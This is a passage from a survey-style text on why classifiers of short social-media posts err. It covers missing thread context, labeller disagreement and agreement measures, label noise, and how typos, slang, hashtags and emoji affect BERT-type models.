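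The usual remedy is to give the model both the post and its parent, with a separator token between them, as in Menini and colleagues' experiment. The pair is normally far shorter than BERT's limit of 512 tokens.

Yu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on replies with and without the parent post. Adding the parent raised the weighted F1 from 0.58 to 0.61. Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores according to how common each label is. After extra training on less reliable labels and on a stance dataset, the score was 0.61 without the parent and 0.64 with it.

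These gains are small. The test set has about 710 comments, so three points is roughly 20 comments. Yu and colleagues tested each version against the simplest one, which used only the reply. The version that added the parent without extra training was not significantly better, but the versions that added both were.

Without the parent comment, RoBERTa got 59 to 61 percent of the labels right. This may be close to the limit for the reply alone, since people who saw only the reply agreed with the final labels in about 62 percent of cases, though on a slightly different set of comments. Adding the parent should have raised this limit a great deal, but RoBERTa reached only 62 to 64 percent with it, so it seems to have used little of the additional information.

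Among the errors fixed by adding the parent post, the most common problem was that the reply alone lacked the necessary information (48 percent). Others involved negation (27 percent) or sarcasm (19 percent). Even with the parent post, the best model had trouble with negation and rhetorical questions.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no reliable benefit from showing BERT the parent comment. They trained it on about 6,000 Wikipedia comments and measured how often it scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The result was 73.5 to 75.9 percent without the parent comment and 73.3 to 74.6 percent with it, depending on the labels and the design.

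The researchers also tried two classifiers trained on far more comments, one of them Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. These improved by 2.6 and 3.6 points when the parent's text was put before the comment, but the gains were not statistically significant. Each test set contained only about 30 toxic comments, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

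Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context-dependent comments are too rare to affect the scores. The arithmetic supports this. If 5 percent of comments depend on the parent comment, and a text-only classifier gets 60 percent of those right by choosing the likelier label, even perfect use of the parent adds only two points of accuracy. Because these comments are rare, the classifier also has few examples from which to learn how a parent changes a label.

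Xenos and colleagues tested this explanation with Perspective on their news comments. They sorted the comments by how much the share of raters who called them toxic changed when the raters saw the parent comment. Adding the parent clearly reduced Perspective's error only for comments whose share had changed by at least 20 percentage points. Across all comments, it made no visible difference.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues compared text-only BERT with three methods that add the conversation, on eight test sets. The table shows the F1 score for the toxic label on the six sets from social media.

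| Test set | Text only | Best version with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Menini and colleagues' tweets, partly corrected | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Only those tweets whose label had changed | 0.194 | 0.220 |
| Reddit conversations found with hate words | 0.803 | 0.811 |
| Gab conversations found with hate words | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| Reddit threads from forums with much abuse | 0.511 | 0.525 |
| Abusive comments from those threads for which the labellers needed context | 0.562 | 0.681 |

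The scores on the tweets are low partly because the researchers put about half of the tweets with changed labels into the test set. The gains are tiny except in the last row. All the comments in that row are abusive, so the share that BERT found can be calculated from the F1 scores. It rose from 39 to 52 percent. The improvements are probably a little exaggerated, because the table shows the best of three versions for each test set.

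Performance also depends on how the conversation is given to the model. The three versions turn the conversation into a separate vector, then combine it with the post. When the researchers instead joined all the texts into one input, BERT did worse than with the post alone on seven of the eight test sets. They attribute this to the model's length limit, which cut off some of the text.

A more recent experiment also found little benefit. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, collected 7,388 pairs of English and Danish posts, most of them tweets. The labellers saw the parent post and decided whether the reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the parent. The replies average 32 tokens and the pairs 84.

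Researchers trained four multilingual models with and without the parent post. Adding it raised the best model's average F1 from 81.6 to 82.0 percent. Two others gained 0.3 points each, and a model pretrained on tweets lost 2 points. Differences of a few tenths mean little here, partly because the researchers used the same posts to choose the best version of each model and to score it.

Adding the parent message hardly improved the models' scores even on the agreement label, although agreement depends on the message being answered. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.71 from the reply alone and between 0.67 and 0.72 with the parent. The wording of many replies presumably shows whether the writer agrees or disagrees.

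*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains from adding the parent tweet when classifying replies as abusive or not. But the labels come mainly from Perspective, and people checked only some of them. If Perspective scored each reply without its parent, as it normally does, the gain can't come from understanding what the reply meant in the conversation. The classifiers may have learned which parent tweets tend to attract abusive replies.

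### Using more of the thread

One way to improve on simple pairing is to show the classifier how the messages are connected. Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025), in *Graphically Speaking*, did this with about 25,000 Reddit comments, labelled by people who had read the whole preceding thread. The labellers marked the context as critical for a third of the abusive comments. One abusive comment, "No u", was part of an exchange that began with a homophobic insult.

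Nouri and colleagues use BERT to compute a vector for each comment in the thread. A graph network with attention weights, similar to HGAT, then links each reply to the comment it answers and every comment to the original post. The model joins the vector this network produces for a comment with the comment's BERT vector and predicts a label.

To keep the graphs small, Nouri and colleagues include only what a Reddit user would typically see before replying: the original post, its five highest-rated replies, the best answer to each of these, and the chain of messages leading to the comment. Three rounds of passing information through the graph gave the best F1 score, 0.762. With three rounds, half of the comments drew on five messages or fewer. They report that the graph model beat both text-only BERT and models that read the thread as one sequence of text.

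Another option is to create more training examples in which the conversation matters. Anuchitanukul and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to write toxic earlier messages for harmless tweets, and labelled the resulting pairs as toxic. Adding these pairs to the real data raised the score on all the tweets from 0.413 to 0.425, and on the tweets with changed labels from 0.220 to 0.264. Training only on artificial examples, in which the earlier messages always mattered, raised the score on the tweets with changed labels to 0.449. But the score on all the tweets fell to 0.237, because the model had learned to predict the opposite of the obvious label.

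Xenos and colleagues suggest first finding the posts that need context. They trained BERT to predict, from the post alone, how much raters' judgments would change if they saw the parent post. Given one post whose judgments clearly changed and one whose judgments did not, BERT scored the first higher about 80 percent of the time. A classifier can often detect that a reply like "Found the short guy!" is ambiguous, even though it can't tell which label is right. A website could use these scores to decide when a moderator should open the thread.

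### The author's other posts

The missing information may also be in what the author wrote elsewhere. Samih and Darwish averaged BERT's predictions over all of a user's tweets on a topic to decide which side the user was on. Alharthi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a user's comment history improved cyberbullying detection, but in their own experiments, information about the account that posted the parent tweet did not help.

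*Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) tests several kinds of context at once: the user's posting history, the forum's rules and the article's title. With this information, two older kinds of neural network could compete with BERT. The paper also raises the question of fairness, since a system that uses a person's record may treat the same comment differently depending on who wrote it. New users have no history to draw on.

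### Giving the thread to a large language model

Results with LLMs have so far been disappointing, although LLMs might be expected to use the parent better than a model trained on a few thousand pairs, since they can accept long threads and learn about conversations during pretraining. In the experiments with German newspaper comments, adding context to GPT-3.5's instructions did not significantly improve its accuracy, though that model is now old.

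A post's stance can depend on earlier messages in the conversation. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) mentions datasets built for this problem, such as MT-CSD, in which a reader may need several earlier turns to identify the stance. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) sorts the errors that models made on conversations about topics absent from their training data. Some models ignored what the same user had said earlier. Others lost track of the topic once the conversation was added, or read too much into a few hints.

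In the largest recent test, Yue and Vance (2026, *"You" Is Not Toxic*) had seven LLMs label comments on news sites for toxicity, with and without the parent comment. Without it, the LLMs tended to flag harmless comments containing "you". Replies deeper in a thread address the other person more often, so the labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 made conversations falsely appear to become more toxic as they went on.

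If the problem were only missing context, showing the parent should have reduced it. People do become more lenient when they see the parent. Among the 9,903 replies that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled, the share that people called toxic fell from 7.2 to 1.2 percent. (This is a larger change than the 5.3 percent of labels that Xenos and colleagues report, probably because the two papers turn the raters' votes into labels differently.)

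Adding the parent post increased Haiku's error instead. Its labels exaggerated the rise in toxicity among replies by 1.29 percentage points for each further level of the thread without the parent, and by 1.59 with it. Qwen, a smaller open model, barely distorted the trend without the parent but did distort it when the parent was included.

Yue and Vance then replaced "you" with "they" and similar words in both the reply and its parent. This removed only 25 percent of Haiku's error when the model was given both messages, compared with 67 percent when it was given each comment alone. With the parent included, something besides the pronoun also contributed to Haiku's error, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

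## Posts on which human labellers disagree

Reading the whole thread settles the label of some replies, but careful labellers disagree about other posts even when they have seen the same text.

Missing context and careless labelling also leave posts with conflicting labels, which makes the three problems easy to confuse. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 2,574 tweets that five crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not, without all five agreeing. Their examples show the difference:

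- Careless labelling: somebody called "In a singular voice, art across the world.." offensive.
- Missing context: "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" opens a thread, and the tone depends on the tweets that follow.
- Label disagreement: "2nd wave about to be a bitch" is easy to understand, but some people find the swear word offensive and others don't.

| Main cause | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, such as attitudes to swearing or politics | 1,699 | 66% |
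| Ambiguity, such as sarcasm or metaphor | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Careless labelling | 12 | 0.5% |

The causes are harder to separate than the table suggests. About 40 percent of the tweets had more than one cause, and a second linguist who sorted 200 of them agreed only moderately with the first. Careless labels are rare in this dataset partly because its creators had already removed unreliable workers.

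Other datasets support the view that much disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, the labellers reviewed their own disagreements and marked some as errors and others as compatible answers. In most of the remaining cases, they disagreed with a colleague's reading but accepted it as valid.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that led to their choice. When labellers were split between hateful and offensive, the words they marked overlapped about as much between people who chose different labels as between people who chose the same one. The labellers probably understood the post the same way but disagreed about what counts as hateful. The overlap doesn't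 fully rule out carelessness, since even someone skimming would notice a slur.

### How several votes become one label

Most datasets keep the majority label. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection that Sandri and colleagues later analysed. It contains 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, each labelled by five American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In every group of five tweets, the researchers hid one that three linguists had labelled unanimously. They discarded a worker's answers for the whole group if the worker mislabelled that tweet, and removed all workers who got fewer than 70 percent of the hidden tweets right.

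The five workers agreed unanimously on 43 percent of the tweets, split four to one on 29 percent, and split three to two on 28 percent. Majority voting hides these splits, even though a label from a 3–2 vote is much less reliable than a unanimous one. If 60 percent of all possible workers would call a tweet offensive, a majority of five randomly chosen workers will call it "not offensive" 32 percent of the time.

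Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately picked many difficult tweets. They estimate that 69 percent of the 400,000 tweets they chose from would get a unanimous vote and 12 percent a 3–2 vote.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people give a post the same label. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016), two people labelled each of 12,214 English tweets as negative, neutral or positive, and they chose the same label for 67.5 percent.

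Some of this agreement is luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck by comparing the disagreement between people with the disagreement they would produce by handing out labels at random in the same proportions:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. In the English tweets, the observed disagreement is 32.5 percent. The whole English collection is 25.9 percent negative, 45.6 percent neutral and 28.5 percent positive, so random labels in these proportions would differ 64.4 percent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.325/0.644, or about 0.50.

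Mozetič and colleagues prefer a version of alpha that treats the three labels as a scale, so a disagreement between negative and positive counts four times as much as one between neutral and either of the others. This version gives a higher value, 0.61, because only 3.4 percent of the English tweets received opposite labels.

Whether an agreement measure takes the order of the labels into account can change how reliable a dataset appears. The two labellers of *NEPSEE* (2026), a set of sentences from Nepali tweets, chose the same label on a five-point scale only 49.5 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29 when it treated all differences alike. But 95.6 percent of the label pairs were at most one step apart, and alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.63 when it took the order into account.

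Agreement measures that correct for chance, such as kappa, can also be low when one label is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people deciding whether tweets were scams agreed more than 97 percent of the time, but their kappa averaged only 0.25. Scams are so rare that two people who say "not a scam" almost every time will nearly always agree by chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) discusses how to interpret these measures when one label is rare.

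### How consistently people label sentiment

Mozetič and colleagues also gave some English tweets to the same person twice. People repeated their own label 78.2 percent of the time, 11 points more often than they matched someone else's. The other 21.8 percent must come from carelessness or from borderline tweets on which a person wavers, not from differences of opinion between people. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends this kind of repeated labelling because it helps separate real differences of view from errors and ambiguity.

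Agreement was lower in the other languages that Mozetič and colleagues tested, ranging from 40 percent for Albanian to 61 percent for Polish. They attribute the worst results to poor labellers. Agreement can also fall within a single project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), agreement among three people labelling tweets fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. In *NaijaSenti* (2022), a collection of Nigerian tweets, labellers agreed least on tweets with mixed feelings.

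Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement between people is roughly the upper limit for a classifier. On the English tweets, their SVM reached an alpha of 0.52, compared with 0.61 between people. However, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a classifier can exceed this limit. Suppose there are two labels, and each labeller independently picks the more popular one 80 percent of the time. Two labellers then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, but a classifier that always picks the more popular label agrees with a labeller 80 percent of the time.

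### What wrong labels do to a score

A careless label is simply wrong, so its effect on a test score is easier to calculate. Suppose there are two labels, a classifier is right on a share *a* of the posts, and a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random. The classifier's answer matches the test label if both are right or if both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time and 8 percent of the labels are wrong, this gives 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.828 + 0.008 = 83.6 percent. Even a perfect classifier would measure only 92 percent. Anyone who knows the share of wrong labels can recover the true accuracy:

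a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.836 − 0.08) / 0.84 = 0.90

Random label errors also shrink the measured gap between two classifiers, here to 0.84 of its true size, but they don't change which one is better on average. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten common test sets are wrong. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models.

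Real labelling errors are often not random. A classifier trained on labels with the same mistakes will tend to repeat them, as BERT did when it misread the same joking tweets that people had misread without seeing the thread. In the example, the classifier's measured accuracy would be 98 percent if all the wrong labels fell on posts it also got wrong, and 82 percent if they all fell on posts it got right.

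### Scores on agreed and disputed posts

Leonardelli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,800 tweets and scored it separately for each level of agreement among labellers. They also had workers relabel 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval, a 2020 competition on offensive language, and used the new votes to break down the scores of 81 competing systems by level of agreement.

| Vote of the five labellers | BERT, F1 | Competition systems, average F1 | Share of the OffensEval sample |
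|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.860 | 0.915 | 76% |
| 4–1 | 0.768 | 0.817 | 15% |
| 3–2 | 0.574 | 0.656 | 10% |

Muhumuza and colleagues found a similar gap on HateXplain. BERT correctly labelled 80.1 percent of the posts on which the labellers were unanimous, but only 57.9 percent of the others, which made up half of the test set.

Much of this gap probably comes from the labels. If 60 percent of all possible workers would call a tweet offensive, and five workers split 3–2 on it, the majority label will be "offensive" only 60 percent of the time. On such tweets, a classifier that always predicted the more popular answer would still match only 60 percent of the labels, so BERT's 0.574 may be close to the best possible score. Some 3–2 votes come from tweets on which opinion is less evenly divided, which leaves a little more room for improvement.

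Sandri and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on disputed tweets also varied with the cause of the disagreement. It correctly labelled 71 percent of tweets that lacked context, 65 percent of those where the labellers' political views were the likely cause, and 64 percent of sarcastic tweets.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates how much classifier error is unavoidable because human labellers disagree. It uses GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, with the emotions merged into seven groups. The ceiling is the accuracy a classifier would reach by always choosing each comment's most likely label. A RoBERTa classifier's label differed from that of a randomly chosen labeller 38.8 percent of the time. At least about a third of this error is unavoidable, and some estimation methods put the share close to 100 percent. The range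 is wide because each comment has only 3.4 labellers on average. Even if 20 percent of people would reject a label, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, so three matching votes are weak evidence of broad agreement.

### Dropping disputed posts

Removing disputed posts from the training data seems to do little harm. BERT scored 0.746 after training on Leonardelli and colleagues' 900 unanimous tweets and 0.745 after training on all 2,700 tweets. It scored 0.639 after training only on 900 tweets with 3–2 votes. Replacing those tweets' labels with random ones lowered the score to 0.505, so even labels decided by close votes contain some useful information. Sandri and colleagues found that adding 3–2 tweets to the training data raised BERT's score on ambiguous tweets slightly, from 65.6 to 66.3.

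Removing disputed posts from the test data is harder to justify because it can inflate a model's score. NEPSEE excludes 1,704 of 4,943 sentences because the two labellers disagreed on whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. Muhumuza and colleagues' BERT model got 69.1 percent of all test posts right, and dropping the disputed half would have raised its accuracy by 11 points without improving the model.

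Posts that labellers would disagree on still appear in real use, where nobody has marked them. BERT may not be able to identify them, since it performed poorly when Leonardelli and colleagues trained it to tell ambiguous tweets from clear ones.

A test set can be easier than real use even if its creators never removed any disputed posts. In the OffensEval sample, 20 percent of the tweets labelled offensive had a 3–2 vote. Leonardelli and colleagues' estimates imply a corresponding share of 39 percent for their 400,000 tweets.

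Posts with close votes should arguably be removed from the test, because a classifier's score on them partly measures how well it guesses which side happened to win. Reporting a separate score for each level of agreement would keep these posts in the test without hiding the problem, but this requires researchers to publish the individual votes.

### Training on the spread of labels

Another remedy is to train the classifier on the labellers' votes instead of the winning label. A 3–2 vote for "offensive" then becomes a target of 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not offensive, called a soft label. The penalty adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives each label, weighted by that label's share of the vote.

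If 60% of labellers call a post offensive, its majority label is "offensive". A classifier trained on that label has a penalty of 0.11 when it gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9 and 0.51 when it gives 0.6, so training pushes it towards certainty. With a soft label, which keeps the 60/40 split, the penalties are 0.98 and 0.67, so the classifier does better by staying at 0.6.

In Muhumuza and colleagues' experiment, soft labels left accuracy on disputed posts almost unchanged, at 57.7 percent. A version with a separate output layer for each of 106 labellers did worse, at 54.5 percent. However, both versions were less confident than the one trained on majority labels when they mislabelled posts that people had split between hateful and offensive. The average probability of the wrong label was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate output layers. A website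 could use these lower probabilities to send doubtful posts to a moderator.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 training methods on six datasets. Training on soft labels, or on each person's label as a separate example, often gave the best results. But both methods also learn from careless labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical model that uses information about the labellers' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On artificial data, the model recovered the correct labels better than traditional ways of combining votes.

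### Scoring against the spread

When labellers disagree, a test can compare the classifier's probability for each label with the share of labellers who chose it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did this for irony in replies from Twitter and Reddit, with about five labellers per reply. The score was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60 percent of the labellers call a reply ironic and the classifier predicts 90 percent, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

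The best system, an LLM, had an average distance of 0.422, so its predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A fine-tuned multilingual relative of RoBERTa reached 0.428, a statistical tie. Always predicting the most common vote from the training data gave 0.518, or about 26 points. Part of the error is chance, because with five labellers a single changed vote shifts the share by 20 points.

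Systems in the competition also had to predict how each labeller would vote. On the irony data, the best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always choosing the most common label. All the labellers in the test data also appeared in the training data, so predicting the votes of new people would presumably be harder.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that such scores measure whether a classifier's probabilities match human opinion, not whether it makes good decisions. A moderator who learns that 60 percent of people would find a post offensive still has to decide whether to remove it.

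## Misspellings, slang, hashtags and emoji

Unusual spelling is mainly a problem for the classifier. Most readers understand "goooood" or "#cutoutthecrap" at once, but a BERT-type classifier first splits such strings into subwords, which may have little to do with the words the author meant.

### What one wrong letter does

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review in which "inspire" is mistyped as "inspird". BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "inspird", so the tokenizer splits it into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", none of which has anything to do with inspiration. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives a similar example, in which "natuee" (for "nature") is split into "nat", "##ue" and "##e".

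Some typos do less harm because they leave the original word pieces intact. For example, "robustnesss", with an extra "s", becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s". BERT can also infer part of a misspelled word's meaning from the words around it.

A ten-word post has few neighbouring words to draw on, though. As a rough illustration, suppose a typo destroys one of the three clues in the earlier clue-counting example. If the classifier guesses whenever the other two disagree, accuracy falls from 78.4 to 70.0 percent. With nine clues, losing one lowers it only from 90.1 to 87.4 percent.

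*Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) reports that, for a classifier built on ChatGPT, a typo in one word changed the label of short film reviews more often than the label of longer Amazon reviews.

Long texts also contain more typos, however, so it may be fairer to compare texts with the same share of wrong letters. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a simple classifier without a neural network sorted ancient Greek papyri by type. With 10 percent of characters wrong, it kept 89 percent of its score on papyri with fewer than 100 letters and 98 percent on longer ones. But Kumar and colleagues found no such advantage for long texts when they tested BERT.

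### The typo experiments of 2020

Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues added typos to the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which BERT had to label positive or negative. They compared typos in three kinds of words. To find the most and least influential word in a sentence, they calculated how strongly the classifier's penalty reacts to a small change in each word's vector. The third kind was a word picked at random. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent:

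| Typos per sentence | In the most influential words | In random words | In the least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

A single typo can cause a drop of 24 points or only about one, depending on which word it changes. Among the types of typo, hitting a neighbouring key did the most damage, especially when it put a digit into a word, and adding an extra letter did the least.

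The figures for random words probably exaggerate the harm of accidental typos, because the published procedure tries several typos on the chosen word and stops as soon as one changes the label. This would explain how accuracy could fall to 39.3 percent, well below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing.

Kumar and colleagues didn't search for harmful typos. They replaced a fixed share of all characters with neighbouring keys and then fine-tuned and tested BERT on the damaged texts. The scores are F1 scores:

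| Wrong characters | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2.5% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The full reviews lost more than the single sentences at every error rate, contrary to the clue-counting argument. But Kumar and colleagues damaged the training texts as well, so the classifier may have learned less from the full reviews.

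These error rates are also high for ordinary posts. If 5 percent of characters are wrong, about 23 percent of five-letter words contain an error, because a word is correct only if all five letters are (0.95⁵ = 0.77). At 10 percent, about 41 percent do.

### Subword counts on real tweets

If unusual words caused most errors on tweets, a vocabulary built from tweets should need far fewer pieces than an ordinary one. Barbieri and colleagues tested this with a second RoBERTa that they trained only on tweets, with its own vocabulary. They counted how many subwords each vocabulary needs for the TweetEval tweets:

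| Task | Ordinary vocabulary | Tweet vocabulary | Extra pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 30.7 | 30.5 | 0.5% |
| Sentiment | 26.7 | 26.2 | 1.4% |
| Emoji | 22.4 | 21.6 | 2.8% |
| Irony | 26.1 | 25.1 | 3.8% |
| Emotion | 27.2 | 25.7 | 5.1% |
| Offensive language | 41.9 | 39.4 | 5.7% |
| Hate speech | 38.6 | 36.0 | 6.8% |

(The percentages are averages over the individual tweets, so they differ slightly from what the other two columns would give.)

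The ordinary vocabulary produces only half a piece more per sentiment tweet, yet RoBERTa-base mislabels about 29 percent of these tweets. The tasks with the most extra pieces aren't consistently the hardest. Offensive language has the second-highest share of extra pieces but the highest score of the seven tasks.

Barbieri and colleagues think splitting words into pieces matters for irony, the one task on which the RoBERTa trained only on tweets beat their other two versions. They suggest that having fewer pieces helps more there because the tweets are unusually short, averaging 79 characters. But splitting adds fewer extra pieces to the irony tweets than to the tweets in three other tasks, where the same model had no such advantage.

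Subword counts miss some typos, because a typo can change a word without adding a piece. In one of Kumar and colleagues' sentences, "and" became "abd", which stays whole because it is in BERT's vocabulary. A one-off typo such as "natuee" would be split under either vocabulary. The counts are therefore more informative about common slang and spelling variants than about accidental typos.

In the typo experiments, one typo in a random word lowered BERT's score on film reviews by 6.8 points. Even if every sentiment tweet contained such a typo and the drop were the same, this would explain less than a quarter of the 29 percent error rate. Word splitting alone therefore can't account for most of the errors. Consistent with this, Xing and colleagues found that unrecognised words are nearly as common in ordinary financial posts as in misclassified ones.

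### Spellings people choose on purpose

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish synthetic misspellings, which a program generates, from natural ones found in real texts. Several of the experiments they review found that synthetic misspellings hurt models more. Real writers often repeat the same mistakes and abbreviations, which a model can learn. In one study, people retyped questions without being allowed to correct themselves, and their errors hurt question-answering models slightly less on average than generated ones.

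Many unusual spellings are also intentional, such as "woooow" to show surprise. Sperduti and Moreo cite a study of Reddit and Twitter data in which word vectors captured such lengthened words fairly well, apparently because people use them in regular ways to express feelings.

BERT has more trouble with lengthened words such as "baddddd" than with typos, at least when it has to judge a word on its own. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, collected lengthened words from 1.6 million tweets and compared them with artificial typos. None of the original subwords survived in 72 percent of the lengthened words, compared with 50 percent of the typos. In most of the remaining lengthened words, all the original subwords survived and the repeated letters added new subwords at the end.

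Li and colleagues then had classifiers decide whether the damaged words were positive or negative. They tested only words that the classifiers had labelled correctly when spelled normally. BERT got 91 percent right when all the original subwords survived, but 56 to 65 percent when none did. Guessing would give 50 percent. The more times a spelling such as "amazinggggg" adds the same subword, the further the word's vector usually moves from the original.

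The experiment used isolated words, so BERT couldn't use the rest of the tweet to guess what "baddddd" means. It also had no chance to learn the tweet spellings, which it could do if fine-tuned on thousands of tweets.

Slang is a relatively small problem. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, rewrote pairs of sentences in an informal style and had a classifier decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing words with slang, such as "gonna" for "going to" or "homie" for "friend", lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points, because BERT-type vocabularies contain most of these words.

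Adding a phrase such as "no cap" or "deadass", which only stresses that the speaker means it, did more harm. ELECTRA-small, a BERT-type model, lost 9.0 points on sentence pairs based on image captions, and RoBERTa-large lost 3.4. The tokenizers handled these phrases well, but the phrases were absent from the training data for this task, and the classifiers often treated them as a sign of contradiction. So a classifier can mislabel a post even when every word is in its vocabulary.

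### Hashtags

BERT's tokenizer separates the hash sign and splits the rest like any other unfamiliar word, ignoring word boundaries. A hashtag such as "#cutoutthecrap" may contain the only clear sign of the author's opinion, so many researchers split hashtags into words before classifying a tweet.

Splitting a hashtag into words is fairly easy for a program. The best system in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation* (2019) found the right split for 92.4 percent of 9,447 hashtags, compared with 98.6 percent for people. Its accuracy fell to 82.1 percent on hashtags of more than three words. Some hashtags can't be split without outside knowledge, such as "#BTVSMB", which stands for a social media breakfast in Burlington, Vermont.

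The same paper tests whether splitting hashtags helps a BLSTM network recognise sentiment. In the 3,384 test tweets where the system split a hashtag, average recall rose from 62.3 to 64.3 percent. Accuracy stayed at 58.6 percent, so the network got better on some labels and worse on others. On all 12,284 test tweets, average recall rose by just half a point. Only 125 of the affected tweets had opinion words in their hashtags and nowhere else, which helps explain the small gain.

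Splitting hashtags into words has given mixed results with BERT-type models. In *Zero-shot hashtag segmentation for multilingual sentiment analysis*, Rodrigues, Inuzuka and colleagues (2021) translated tweets from five languages into English and classified them with DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and two versions of RoBERTa. They compared plain translation with two methods that also split the hashtags and translated them separately. With splitting, the best F1 score rose from 73.1 to 76.4 for Arabic, from 77.9 to 80.9 for Italian and from 83.1 to 84.1 for German, but fell from 85.0 to 84.8 for Spanish and from 56.0 to 54.3 for Hindi.

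These gains may come mostly from better translation, since a translation program can do little with an unsplit German hashtag. A classifier working on English tweets doesn't need a translation, so the experiment doesn't show how much splitting hashtags would help it.

### Emoji

The effect of an emoji depends on the tokenizer. ELECTRA-small, which has the same type and size of vocabulary as BERT, replaces every emoji it doesn't know with the same unknown-symbol marker, so the model can't tell them apart. RoBERTa's byte-based vocabulary represents each emoji as a distinct byte sequence, but the model has to learn what the sequences mean.

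Aluguvelly measured the effect by replacing nouns and verbs with emoji, for example "man" with an emoji of a man. On sentence pairs based on image captions, the replacements lowered ELECTRA-small's accuracy from 89.1 to 80.9 percent and RoBERTa-large's from 93.1 to 85.1 percent. On a second set with more varied texts, both models lost less than one percentage point.

Two remedies worked differently on the two models:

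| Model | No remedy | Emoji turned back into words | Informal examples in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 80.9 | 88.7 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

Training helped ELECTRA-small less, which makes sense because it can't learn to tell emoji apart when the tokenizer has replaced them all with the same marker. RoBERTa-large still receives their bytes, and it learned the emoji well enough that describing them in words gave no extra benefit.

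The experiment's texts are harder to classify than most tweets, because people usually add emoji to a complete sentence instead of replacing words with them. The word descriptions are also unusually accurate, since Aluguvelly knew which substitutions to reverse.

Gains on real tweets are smaller. *Analyzing Gender Polarity in Short Social Media Texts with BERT* tests descriptions of more than 800 emoji in a classifier that predicts whether a celebrity's tweet was written by a man or a woman. Accuracy rose from 77.6 to 78.1 percent when the tweets included the names of other accounts, and from 78.1 to 79.0 percent when they didn't. These gains may not carry over to other tasks. The tweets came from only 37 celebrities, and it isn't clear whether the comparison runs removed the emoji or left them in as computer codes.

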